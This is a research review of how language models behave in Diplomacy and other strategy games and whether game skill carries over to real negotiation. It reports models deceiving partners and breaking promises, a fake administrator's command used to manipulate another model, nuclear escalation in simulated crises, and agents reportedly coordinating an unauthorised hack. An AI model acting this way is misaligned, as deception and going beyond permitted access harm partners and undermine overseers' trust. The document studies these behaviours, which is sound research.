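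A ranking of models that is correct under one set of rules may not hold under another. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most of any model when contracts were available and when partners stayed the same, but the least when partners changed. The small Qwen model ranked first when partners changed and second from last when they stayed the same. The margins of error are wide, especially for changing partners, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, it would be risky to choose a model for a market with changing partners based on its results against the same opponents.

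The experiments may also exaggerate the effect of real contracts, because they enforce contracts perfectly. In the board game with coloured chips, a player who cannot make a payment under an automatic contract immediately loses all its points. A company that breaks a contract may instead face a slow lawsuit, which it may win if the other side can't prove what was agreed. Most business deals fall between automatic enforcement and Diplomacy, and many deals between states are closer to Diplomacy.

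Most of the tests from 2026 also involve few players. The game with chips has two, and so do three of the four games in *CoopEval*. Nobody can form an alliance against a third player in these games, so they leave out the main activity in Diplomacy. *SidConArena* has more players, but none of them can break a promise. The most direct test would let current language models negotiate freely on the full Diplomacy board both with and without enforcement, but none of the studies does this.

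The number of players also affects who gains from a contract. In a two-player dilemma, an enforceable contract can make both players better off. In DeepMind's Diplomacy games, a contract between France and Germany raised their chances of winning only by lowering those of the other five players. Similarly, if no company had been able to break the lysine cartel's agreement, feed producers would have paid even more.

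## Language models in games with different deadlines, information and goals

Rule changes other than enforceable contracts also alter how language models behave. Researchers have put models into games that end on a known turn, hide part of the board or give each player a secret goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which played several of these games, rarely used nuclear weapons in simulated crises without a deadline but used them in every crisis that had one. It acted against 15% of its announcements in one simple game and 97% in another.

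### One tested model, always playing France

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tests every model under the same conditions on the ordinary Diplomacy board. The tested model always plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model small enough to run on a home computer. Players exchange three rounds of messages before they move, and the game stops at the end of 1925 if nobody has won. Each model plays 20 games.

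France's score is the number of years it survives, counted from 1900, plus the number of supply centres it holds at the end. A France that reaches 1925 with 12 centres gets 25 + 12 = 37 points. If France wins before 1925, it also gets a point for each year left. Survival counts for a lot, since a France that loses its last centre in 1913 gets 13 points, while one that still holds a single centre in 1925 gets 26.

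Larger models mostly scored higher. Scores also tended to rise with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation of 0.65 suggests that the test partly measures general ability. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so some of the differences in score may come from how well a model writes legal orders.

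Instructions also affected how well a model played. In a separate test, Devstral-Small won three out of ten games as France with the basic instructions, and nine out of ten after the researchers rewrote them to discourage holding still and demand attacks. A low score may therefore reflect a passive style that a few sentences of instructions can change.

Other features of the test probably inflate the scores. France is one of the better countries to play, as the games between copies of Cicero showed, and the opponents are weak. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weaker models but held back against stronger ones, so its results against Devstral-Small are a poor guide to how it would play against equals.

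Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's o3 had the two highest scores. When players could exchange messages, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large 79% of the time. In games without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, a gap that equally good models would show only about 2% of the time.

The researchers suspect that good relations held o3 back. Players usually become less friendly to a power as it grows, but o3 stayed on good terms with the others even with a large army, and it may have been reluctant to take centres from its friends. This is possible, but the evidence for it is thin. The published probabilities imply that o3's lead changed by about 2.5 points between the two versions, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the change could easily be due to chance.

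The researchers also tested persuasion on its own. They set up a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one turn of talks to change that. They told it which method to use, and counted a success whenever another power stopped calling Turkey an enemy. Lying worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly worked. The most successful method, at 31%, was a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey.

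Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the powers that Turkey had to persuade. A person would be unlikely to obey a rival who claimed to be the administrator, so this kind of success shows skill at exploiting a weakness in a particular program and overstates how persuasive the model would be with people.

### Which promises France broke

To measure reliability, the researchers followed four of the models through eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identified the promises in France's messages, and a second copy checked whether France's next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between.

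The kind of promise made a large difference. The table gives the share of each kind that a model broke.

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support another power's unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

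According to *Democratizing Diplomacy*, this pattern suggests that the models had some grasp of strategic trade-offs, since they broke the promises that would have limited them most. But mistakes in writing orders could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise not to attack Germany by doing almost anything else, but to keep a promise of support it has to name the right unit, move and province. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that meant to help but wrote the order wrongly would seem to have betrayed its partner.

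The overall rates of broken promises also depend on what each model promised. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 but broken each kind as often as it actually did, its overall rate would have been about 40%, which would close roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

To check the judging, the researchers had three judges read the same 50 messages. They agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so the test measured the model's consistency, not its accuracy. The judges also looked only at the next set of orders, so they could count France as having broken its word if it promised help in the autumn and gave it the following spring.

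### Secret goals and a hidden board

Diplomacy players can see every unit on the board and know that everyone else wants 18 centres. Real negotiators often know much less. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which players have to find out what their rivals have and want.

The game is a simplified variant of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which belong to four regions. Each player's secret goal is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they own or border, and only the actions they take or that target them. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages, but no agreement is binding. A player can also place up to two troops a turn on someone else's territory.

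In one game, the model playing Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted. It made alliances with both Blue and Green, then talked Blue into attacking Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and rebuilt the alliance. It used Blue's troops to strengthen itself and won by attacking Blue.

Players have fairly little to hide about their goals, because four regions make only two diagonal pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or completely different ones. In 1915, by contrast, Sonnino had to work out how much territory Austria would give up, when, and whether its parliament would agree. Still, Yellow's lie about its goal has no equivalent in Diplomacy, where nobody would believe a player who claimed not to want more centres.

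O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and staff at their university, who played 82 games in total, each against three language models. The researchers then had models play from the same 82 starting positions, assigning six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, to seats at random. The middle column of the table shows the average over these assignments, which they call the reference agents.

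| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

An equal share of wins would be 25%. The humans did much better than the reference agents and about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast. But the humans were not experts like the regulars in Cicero's league. They had the rules and an optional tutorial, and none played more than six games.

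People bargained harder than the models. They walked away from more negotiations, although the paper's introduction and appendix give their rate of closing deals as 73.5% instead of 83.5%. They also made more counteroffers and seldom promised troops. The models were much more willing to strengthen a rival in return for goodwill.

According to the paper's summary, humans are significantly less reliable partners than the models. The results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference of about five points between humans and the reference agents could easily be due to chance.

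Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the humans did and won about as often, so keeping agreements can't have hurt its chances much. But a model that read the players' private reasoning judged that Gemini had deceived its partner in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the reference agents. A player can conceal a goal or flatter an ally and still keep every agreement.

### What silence cost and what deception earned

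The researchers then changed one thing at a time about a single player, using 162 starting positions. When that player could not negotiate, it won 12.3% of its games, down from 22.2%. The other three could still talk to each other, so the drop shows the effect of being the only silent player. By contrast, nobody could talk in the silent version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Being left out of the talks can hurt a player a lot, even if talking favours no one in particular when everyone can take part.

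The win rate fell to 16.7% when the player was told to stick to one partner, though this could be chance. The player kept 77.0% of its agreements, compared with 70.6%. Dealing with the same partner every turn may have made it more reliable, much as the models in *CoopEval* cooperated more when they kept the same partner.

When the researchers told a player to use deception where necessary, it won 32.7% of its games. The share of negotiations in which it deceived its partner rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Most of the extra deception must therefore have involved something other than breaking agreements.

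The extra wins may not have come from deception. The instruction also told the player to convince others that whatever helped it was good for them too, which is advice about persuasion. Two other instructions worked nearly as well without mentioning deceit. A player told to ask for more in each deal won 30.9% of its games, and so did one told to seek troops from its rivals. The models may have been too accommodating, so that almost any instruction to bargain harder would have helped.

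The hidden board also makes betrayal safer than it is in Diplomacy. If Yellow attacks Green after promising not to, Blue may never find out, whereas Diplomacy players' orders become public as soon as the turn ends. Games averaged only about eight rounds, so victims had little time to retaliate. Deception probably helped players more in this game than it would help firms or governments that deal with each other for years and hear about each other's behaviour.

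Players who can hide information don't always need to lie. *Age of LLM* (2026) studies a one-on-one war game between language models in which part of the board is also hidden. It compares what the models told their opponents with what they did on the same half-turn. The models announced about 41% of ordinary production but only 14% of the silos they built for their most powerful weapons, an omission that a count of broken promises would miss. Nobody had told them to conceal anything, but the pattern doesn't prove that they had a deliberate policy of secrecy.

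### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models lead two rival nuclear powers through a crisis. The game has only two players, so neither can look for an ally, and no third state can step in when one is about to win. Whatever territory one player gains, the other loses. The results therefore do not show how models choose partners or hold an alliance together, but they suggest how much a deadline can change a model's conduct.

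Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and declared what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the declaration. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game at once.

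Nine of the games had no deadline in the scenario, although they stopped after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set an earlier deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with a deadline. A tournament that used only one kind of game would have produced a ranking that looked decisive but was misleading.

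Payne scored each action on a scale that the models did not see. Nuclear alerts and demonstrations began at 125, the use of smaller nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a full-scale attack at 850, while all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

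Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions. It often threatened a full-scale attack but never launched one. Gemini was more erratic and the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 also reached that level twice, but only through accidents in the simulation, which sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme.

In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full-scale nuclear attack and won outright.

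A small calculation shows why a losing player might do this. Suppose restraint gives it a 30% chance of recovering if the game goes on, while a drastic escalation gives it a 20% chance of winning. Restraint is better while turns remain. On the last turn, restraint means certain defeat but escalation still has a 20% chance of winning, so the player loses nothing by escalating, at least within the game.

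This differs from the breakdown of cooperation before a known last round, when players cheat their partners, because here the player is gambling to avoid defeat. How tempting the gamble is depends on the scoring. In Cicero's league, a player who was behind in 1908 still got a share of the points for the centres it held and could lose that share in a reckless attack, whereas Payne's losing players had no such share to protect.

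The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios. The games without a deadline were mostly about alliances or about a rising power challenging a declining one. The games with a deadline included a government fighting for its survival and a state that feared a nuclear first strike. Leaders in those situations might escalate even with plenty of time. Payne acknowledges this problem and notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

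In every game, the models had 30 options, and none ever chose any of the eight that were concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of cases. Payne suggests that their training may discourage giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also be part of the reason, since escalation gained territory and there was nothing to trade. Castlereagh, by contrast, was able to settle a dangerous quarrel over Saxony by finding land elsewhere for Prussia.

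### Announcements that nobody has to honour

Simpler games make it easier to compare what a model announces with what it does. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six well-known games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, and each chose an action after seeing all the announcements. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

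When all five agents used the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, and each model's share varied widely across the games. Claude broke none in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but 61.9% in one where a single volunteer had to take a loss for everybody. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the first game and 96.7% in the diner's dilemma.

In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Each gets 3 points if all of them order the cheap meal, and 2 if all order the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and ended up with 2 points each. The Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which took no points from the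 other diners. They got 2.99 points on average.

Where the rates were highest, agents had planned more than 90% of their broken announcements, writing privately that they intended to announce one thing and do another. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in the volunteering game. Agents there could see who else had offered to pay before they acted, so some may have had good reason to change their choice. The models also wrote these plans because they were asked to, and the plans may not reflect what determined their choices.

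Behavior could also change quickly with experience. All the Claude agents acted against their announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. A test of only the first round would have made Claude look completely unreliable.

Mixing the models caused a different problem, because some treated an announcement as a commitment and adjusted their actions to it, while others treated it as non-binding. Shi and colleagues found that this produced gaps of up to 5 points between the models' average payoffs, which appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The same problem could arise in a Diplomacy tournament between different companies' models. A model might do well because the others take its messages literally, and lose that advantage among players who don't.

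Non-binding messages can make a weak player's choices more consistent. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play two-player games for ten rounds without telling them when the game would end. Without messages, the models switched between their two possible actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each player could send one sentence before choosing, switching fell to 18.9%. Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, account for most of this drop, because they had switched in more than 90% of rounds without messages.

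This measure doesn't show whether the models kept their word, because a player who promises to cooperate and then defects in all ten rounds counts as perfectly steady. The models also switched back and forth in a game where one action is always better for both players, which suggests confusion more than strategy. When the models could exchange messages, both players chose the mutually beneficial action more often. So talk can improve a weak model's results by helping it settle on a sensible course, without making it better at influencing others.

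### Why broken-promise rates are so hard to compare

These studies all produce a percentage that looks like a measure of untrustworthiness, but the percentages count different things.

| Study | What counts as a breach | Who or what decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | The next orders do not fulfil a promise | Two copies of GPT-4o | 35% to 51% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | A player does not carry out an agreement | GPT-5.2 finds the agreements, and a program checks the actions | 22% to 35% |
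| Payne | An action differs from the declared intention | Direct comparison | About 25% to 50% |
| Shi and colleagues | An action differs from the announcement | Direct comparison | 0% to 98.6% |

In Payne's simulation, a leader who threatens a nuclear strike and then holds back counts as inconsistent, even though the leader has broken no promise and the other side would welcome the restraint. By Payne's account of each turn, a model learned what its opponent had declared only after both had acted, so a declaration could build or damage a reputation but could not mislead anyone about the current turn. Claude matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale it went further than it had declared 70% of the time. An opponent who relied on its average match rate of about three-quarters would therefore trust its declarations too much at those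 middle levels, where the stakes were higher.

Even within one game, the same conduct can yield very different rates, depending on what is counted. Suppose a model sends 50 messages and makes ten promises. Six are promises to stay out of provinces it had no plans to enter, and it keeps them all. The other four are promises of support. It keeps one, fails to keep two because it writes invalid orders, and deliberately breaks the fourth, betraying its ally.

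| What we count | Breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All broken promises, as a share of messages | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| All broken promises, as a share of promises | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Broken promises of support | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Deliberate betrayals, as a share of promises | 1 of 10 | 10% |

This model can look honest or treacherous depending on whether one cites the 6% figure or the 75% figure. The much higher rates for newer models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* don't show that models have become less honest, because the low rates for Cicero and its human opponents were shares of messages.

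Comparisons with states are even less reliable. Allies have honoured between half and three-quarters of the commitments that a war tested, and the humans in *Cooperate to Compete* kept 65.4% of their agreements. These figures are close by coincidence, since war tests only some alliances, whereas a player can find out within minutes whether the other side meant a promise. The stakes also differ, because a government that keeps its promise may lose thousands of soldiers, while a player risks only losing a game.

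The comparison between humans and models inside *Cooperate to Compete* is much sounder, since both played from the same starting positions and the same program checked what they did. But the models promised troops far more often than people did, and the published rates don't show how often each side kept that kind of promise.

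## Whether skill in the game carries over to real negotiation

Even an accurate count of every broken promise in a set of Diplomacy games shows only what the players did in those games. External validity is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in others, and how much of it a Diplomacy result needs depends on what someone wants to conclude.

### Three claims that a game result might support

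The most modest claim is that an AI system can do something at all, such as deceive a human rival by winning their trust and then attacking. One well-documented game can establish this if the researchers rule out luck, software faults and human help. Failure is weaker evidence that a system lacks the ability, because the rules, the instructions or a time limit may have prevented it from succeeding.

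To show that one system is better than another, or better than people, researchers need more evidence from many games played under equal conditions. Even then, the result may not hold under other conditions. In Payne's simulated crises, for example, a deadline reversed the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.2.

The most ambitious claim is that a system would succeed in a real coalition. To support it, someone would have to show that systems with higher game scores also do better in real negotiations, or at least in realistic ones with something at stake. For example, it would be good evidence if a company let ten AI systems negotiate supply contracts and those with the best Diplomacy scores got the best terms. Cicero's developers did not make such a comparison, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* does not include one.

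### What a correlation with general ability means

There is still a reasonable case that skill carries over. A Diplomacy player has to plan ahead, persuade others to help and work out what six rivals want, all at once. *Democratizing Diplomacy* contrasts this with tests of one skill at a time, and argues that the game is too open-ended for a model to win with memorised answers. The correlation of 0.65 between the models' scores and their Chatbot Arena ratings also means the scores measure more than luck.

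But Chatbot Arena doesn't test negotiation, and general ability alone could produce the correlation. If two tests have nothing in common except that both depend on general ability, the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with that ability. If both of those are 0.8, the tests will correlate at

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

which is almost exactly the published figure. A model that can follow long instructions, keep track of a long text and write valid orders would do well on both without any particular talent for alliances.

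Finding a separate strategic skill would take a third measure, such as results in real negotiations. The researchers could then ask whether game scores predict those results among models of equal general ability. The usual statistic for this is the partial correlation. If G is the game score, N the negotiation result and A general ability, it is

(r(G,N) − r(G,A) · r(N,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(N,A)²))

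where r is the ordinary correlation between two measures. Suppose game scores correlate at 0.5 with negotiation results and general ability correlates with them at 0.7. With a correlation of 0.65 between game scores and general ability, the partial correlation is only 0.08. The game score looked like a useful predictor, but it adds almost nothing to the general rating. If game scores had correlated with negotiation results at 0.7 as well, the partial correlation would be 0.45, and the game would be measuring something of its own.

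*Democratizing Diplomacy* found that models' scores differed less in the game than on ordinary language tests. The paper suggests that strategic reasoning may stop improving much beyond a fairly small model size. Alternatively, the game score may hide real differences in skill, because it is based largely on years survived against weak opponents.

### DeepMind's caution

Some of the people who built Diplomacy programs doubted early on that the game closely resembled the world. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) describe DeepMind programs that learned to play the version without communication between players. The researchers call Diplomacy "a very abstract game", much like chess or checkers despite its armies and provinces, and think it unlikely that anyone could reduce real situations to that level of abstraction.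 Their programs needed to know the rules and see the whole position between turns. Businesses might use the same method, but only if someone could simulate them accurately, which the researchers expect to be hard.

This applies less directly to language models. A model that can read a draft treaty doesn't need it converted into a board position, so it can at least take part in the talks. It is not yet known whether its Diplomacy score predicts how well it would do in them.

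Even within the game, the DeepMind results show how much a ranking can depend on the opponents. Two of the programs, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, learned by repeatedly looking for good replies to earlier versions of themselves. Against six copies of a program that imitated human players, FPPI-1 scored 26.4% and FPPI-2 scored 19.4%. But FPPI-2 scored 22.4% against six copies of FPPI-1, while FPPI-1 scored 4.5% against six copies of FPPI-2. The published scores contradict the statement in the paper's text that FPPI-2 was the best of the new programs against every opponent.

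Anthony and colleagues also looked for opponents that could exploit their programs, and the strongest of these opponents won 48% of the time. A program that played well against one group of players could therefore still do badly against someone who had studied its habits, as a real negotiating partner might.

### Chess lessons and school marks

Psychologists have studied a similar question about chess. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, distinguish near transfer, in which a skill helps with a closely related task, from far transfer, in which it helps with a loosely related one. Someone who can drive one car can soon drive another model, but learning Latin may do little for mathematics. According to one old theory, a skill carries over to the extent that two tasks share features. Chess masters know tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, and this knowledge has little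 use away from the board.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. As *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out, this may be because able people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. To find out whether chess itself improves cognitive ability, researchers have to give chess lessons to some children and compare them with others.

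When Sala and Gobet pooled such studies, children who had chess lessons did 0.34 standard deviations better than those who did not. *Your move* reports that the analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who had lessons and 2,433 who did not, and takes the result as a sign that chess skills transfer to schoolwork. Sala and Gobet are much more doubtful, because nearly all the studies compared chess with no new activity. Children may try harder because an activity is new or because they expect it to help. Only one study gave the comparison group another activity, and in that study the benefit of chess was 0.10.

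They found the same pattern for other kinds of training. When the comparison group also did something new, the benefit of music lessons fell from 0.25 to 0.03, and the benefit of memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Memory training did produce near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45. The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet and found a benefit of 0.234, arguing that Sala and Gobet had excluded near-transfer results inconsistently.

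These studies tested children and adolescents, mostly on schoolwork and intelligence tests. Diplomacy also has more in common with coalition talks than chess has with arithmetic. If skill carries over between activities that share features, good players' judgement of allies should carry over to real negotiation, but the game would not prepare them to get an agreement through a parliament.

A high score in Diplomacy may predict ability elsewhere even if practicing the game doesn't improve that ability. Chess strength, for example, can be a sign of high cognitive ability even if chess lessons do nothing to raise it. Similarly, a language model that has never trained on Diplomacy may score well because it is generally capable, and that capability would be useful elsewhere. A program built for the game, like DeepMind's, may get the same score from knowledge of the board, so its score is weaker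 evidence of what it could do outside the game.

### Diplomacy in the classroom

University teachers have used Diplomacy for years, which offers a rough test of what people learn from it. Hendrickson (2025) writes in *Risk and Realism* that teachers value the game because its rules resemble neorealism, the theory that states compete because no authority stands above them. A reviewer in *Military Strategy Magazine* objects that the game is more about military operations than strategy and does not teach players to use a variety of resources.

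Arnold noted that the game has no counterpart to the ethnic and religious ties between Russia and Serbia, which he had to cover separately. It also has no nuclear weapons, which he thought a future version could add. He changed the incentives by linking the result to coursework. The winning team did not have to write the five-page reflection paper, the next two teams wrote one page, and the fourth wrote two and a half.

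Arnold's students invented demilitarised zones and ways to check whether an ally was keeping its word. Some neighbouring players left each other alone without discussing it. Arnold later used these episodes to explain why states cooperate more when they expect to meet again. He also reports that students learned a good deal of European geography, and that students from other subjects took an interest sooner than in his other introductory course. But he had never taught this course without the game, so he couldn't compare results with and without it.

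Mattlin thought the game lacked peacemakers and a proper way to negotiate its ending. He let the remaining teams end the game by signing an agreed ranking, and they had to move units and hand over territory until the board matched it. He also added mediators. In the first year, the first team eliminated took this role, but its students found it hard to stop thinking like players, and the other teams did not trust them to be neutral. After that, he set up a separate mediating team from the start.

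Both of the later games ended in a mediated agreement, so the students practised a kind of negotiation that players of the ordinary game hardly ever do. In 2016 the mediators' first attempt failed. They came back with a detailed plan and persuaded the teams in an order they had worked out beforehand, including Russia, which seemed about to move from second place to first. In 2017 Italy refused to sign unless another team gave it territory, but gave in when that team refused.

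In discussions after the game, students found that others had read their moves quite differently from how they had meant them. Some had signalled distrust while trying to show trust. This is probably the most useful lesson for a future negotiator. Of 42 students who gave feedback, 40 thought they had learned the material better than they would have in an ordinary lecture course, though this is self-reported.

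Mattlin also asked students where they thought international relations were heading. After weeks of playing the game, only one of 31 expected a struggle of all against all like the one it simulates. He had not asked them before the course, so he could not tell whether the game had changed anyone's mind. Neither teacher measured how well students bargained before and after the course. Their courses suggest that the game is a good way to get people talking about theories of international relations, but not that it makes them better negotiators.

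### What one model learned from training

Training a language model on Diplomacy is closer to the experiments with chess lessons. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined two attempts to train a large Qwen model on full-press games, with 6,400 game records in all. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up, with smaller rewards and penalties for other behaviour. One attempt raised the model's score and the other failed.

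To find out what had changed, the researchers ran game records through a second language model and tracked which patterns in its internal activity became more or less common. During the successful attempt, the trained model increasingly imitated Napoleon, using imperial titles. The researchers also found changes in how it questioned other players, divided the map into spheres of influence and corrected its own reasoning.

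Some of what the model learned had little to do with strategy. It received 0.02 points for each message it sent while units were moving, and it began sending the same message more than once. This habit then carried over to its private diary, where it wrote duplicate entries that earned nothing.

The clearest early difference between the two attempts was whether the model had learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. This difference appeared in the sixth of 25 training rounds, three rounds before the scores diverged. Some of the improvement in score may therefore have come from learning to operate the software.

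In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues told an untrained Qwen model to imitate ten behaviours they had identified during training. Its average score as France was 43.65, 14.2% higher than the 38.20 it averaged under the ordinary instructions. The paper describes ten games in each group, but its significance test is consistent with 20. If there were ten and the published spreads are standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

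The results come only from Diplomacy, so they don't show whether the trained model would negotiate any better elsewhere. The chess research suggests a test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Diplomacy and another for just as long on a game without negotiation, then have both negotiate contracts of a kind neither has seen. The second copy is necessary because almost any long training with software tools might make a model better at long tasks.

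### What wargames with AI players can establish

Mattlin's students made peace under rules that allowed a negotiated ending. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players instead escalated after a change in the game's objective. They played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players at first set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. After League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

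League and Dawson had expected escalation because Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. One explanation for such results is that models learn from a large literature on deterrence and coercion and a much smaller one on calming a crisis. League and Dawson think the objectives of the game may matter more. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so they do not claim to know which difference was responsible.

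A few runs can easily mislead. A model that uses nuclear weapons in half of all runs has a one in eight chance of avoiding them in three runs in a row, but only about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding them in ten in a row.

League and Dawson want wargames that work like experiments, with controlled variables, a clear hypothesis and enough runs to measure the effect of chance. This is hard with people, whose backgrounds and moods differ and who cannot replay a crisis hundreds of times. AI players can repeat a game far more often, but they have biases and sometimes invent facts, especially in long games. Games also put more pressure on players to act than real crises do.

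Enough runs of such a game could show that a model will escalate under some objective, and that one objective leads to more escalation than another. But more runs would not show what the model would recommend to a real government, which seldom has one fixed objective and can usually wait. To find that out, the researchers would have to vary the objective, the wording and the available moves, and see which results stay the same.

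### Persuasion and coordination outside games

Researchers can also study some of these abilities directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board to organise a multi-day hack of the website Hugging Face. Evidence that many AI agents can coordinate without being told to therefore no longer comes only from games.

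Large controlled experiments have tested persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it in the same analysis.

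| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had competed for an average of nearly nine years. They moved opinion further than ordinary workers did, but they had also helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Their lead over the tournament's best performers was only about one point, which could be chance. Success at a game of persuasion seems to have helped somewhat with ordinary people, though perhaps not much more than natural talent and a little practice would have.

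AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from writing more, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying and practising against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. A negotiator with a week to reply and a staff to check the claims would be harder to overwhelm.

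The last experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Changing someone's mind briefly may be enough to get a signature, but partners in a four-year coalition have time to reconsider.

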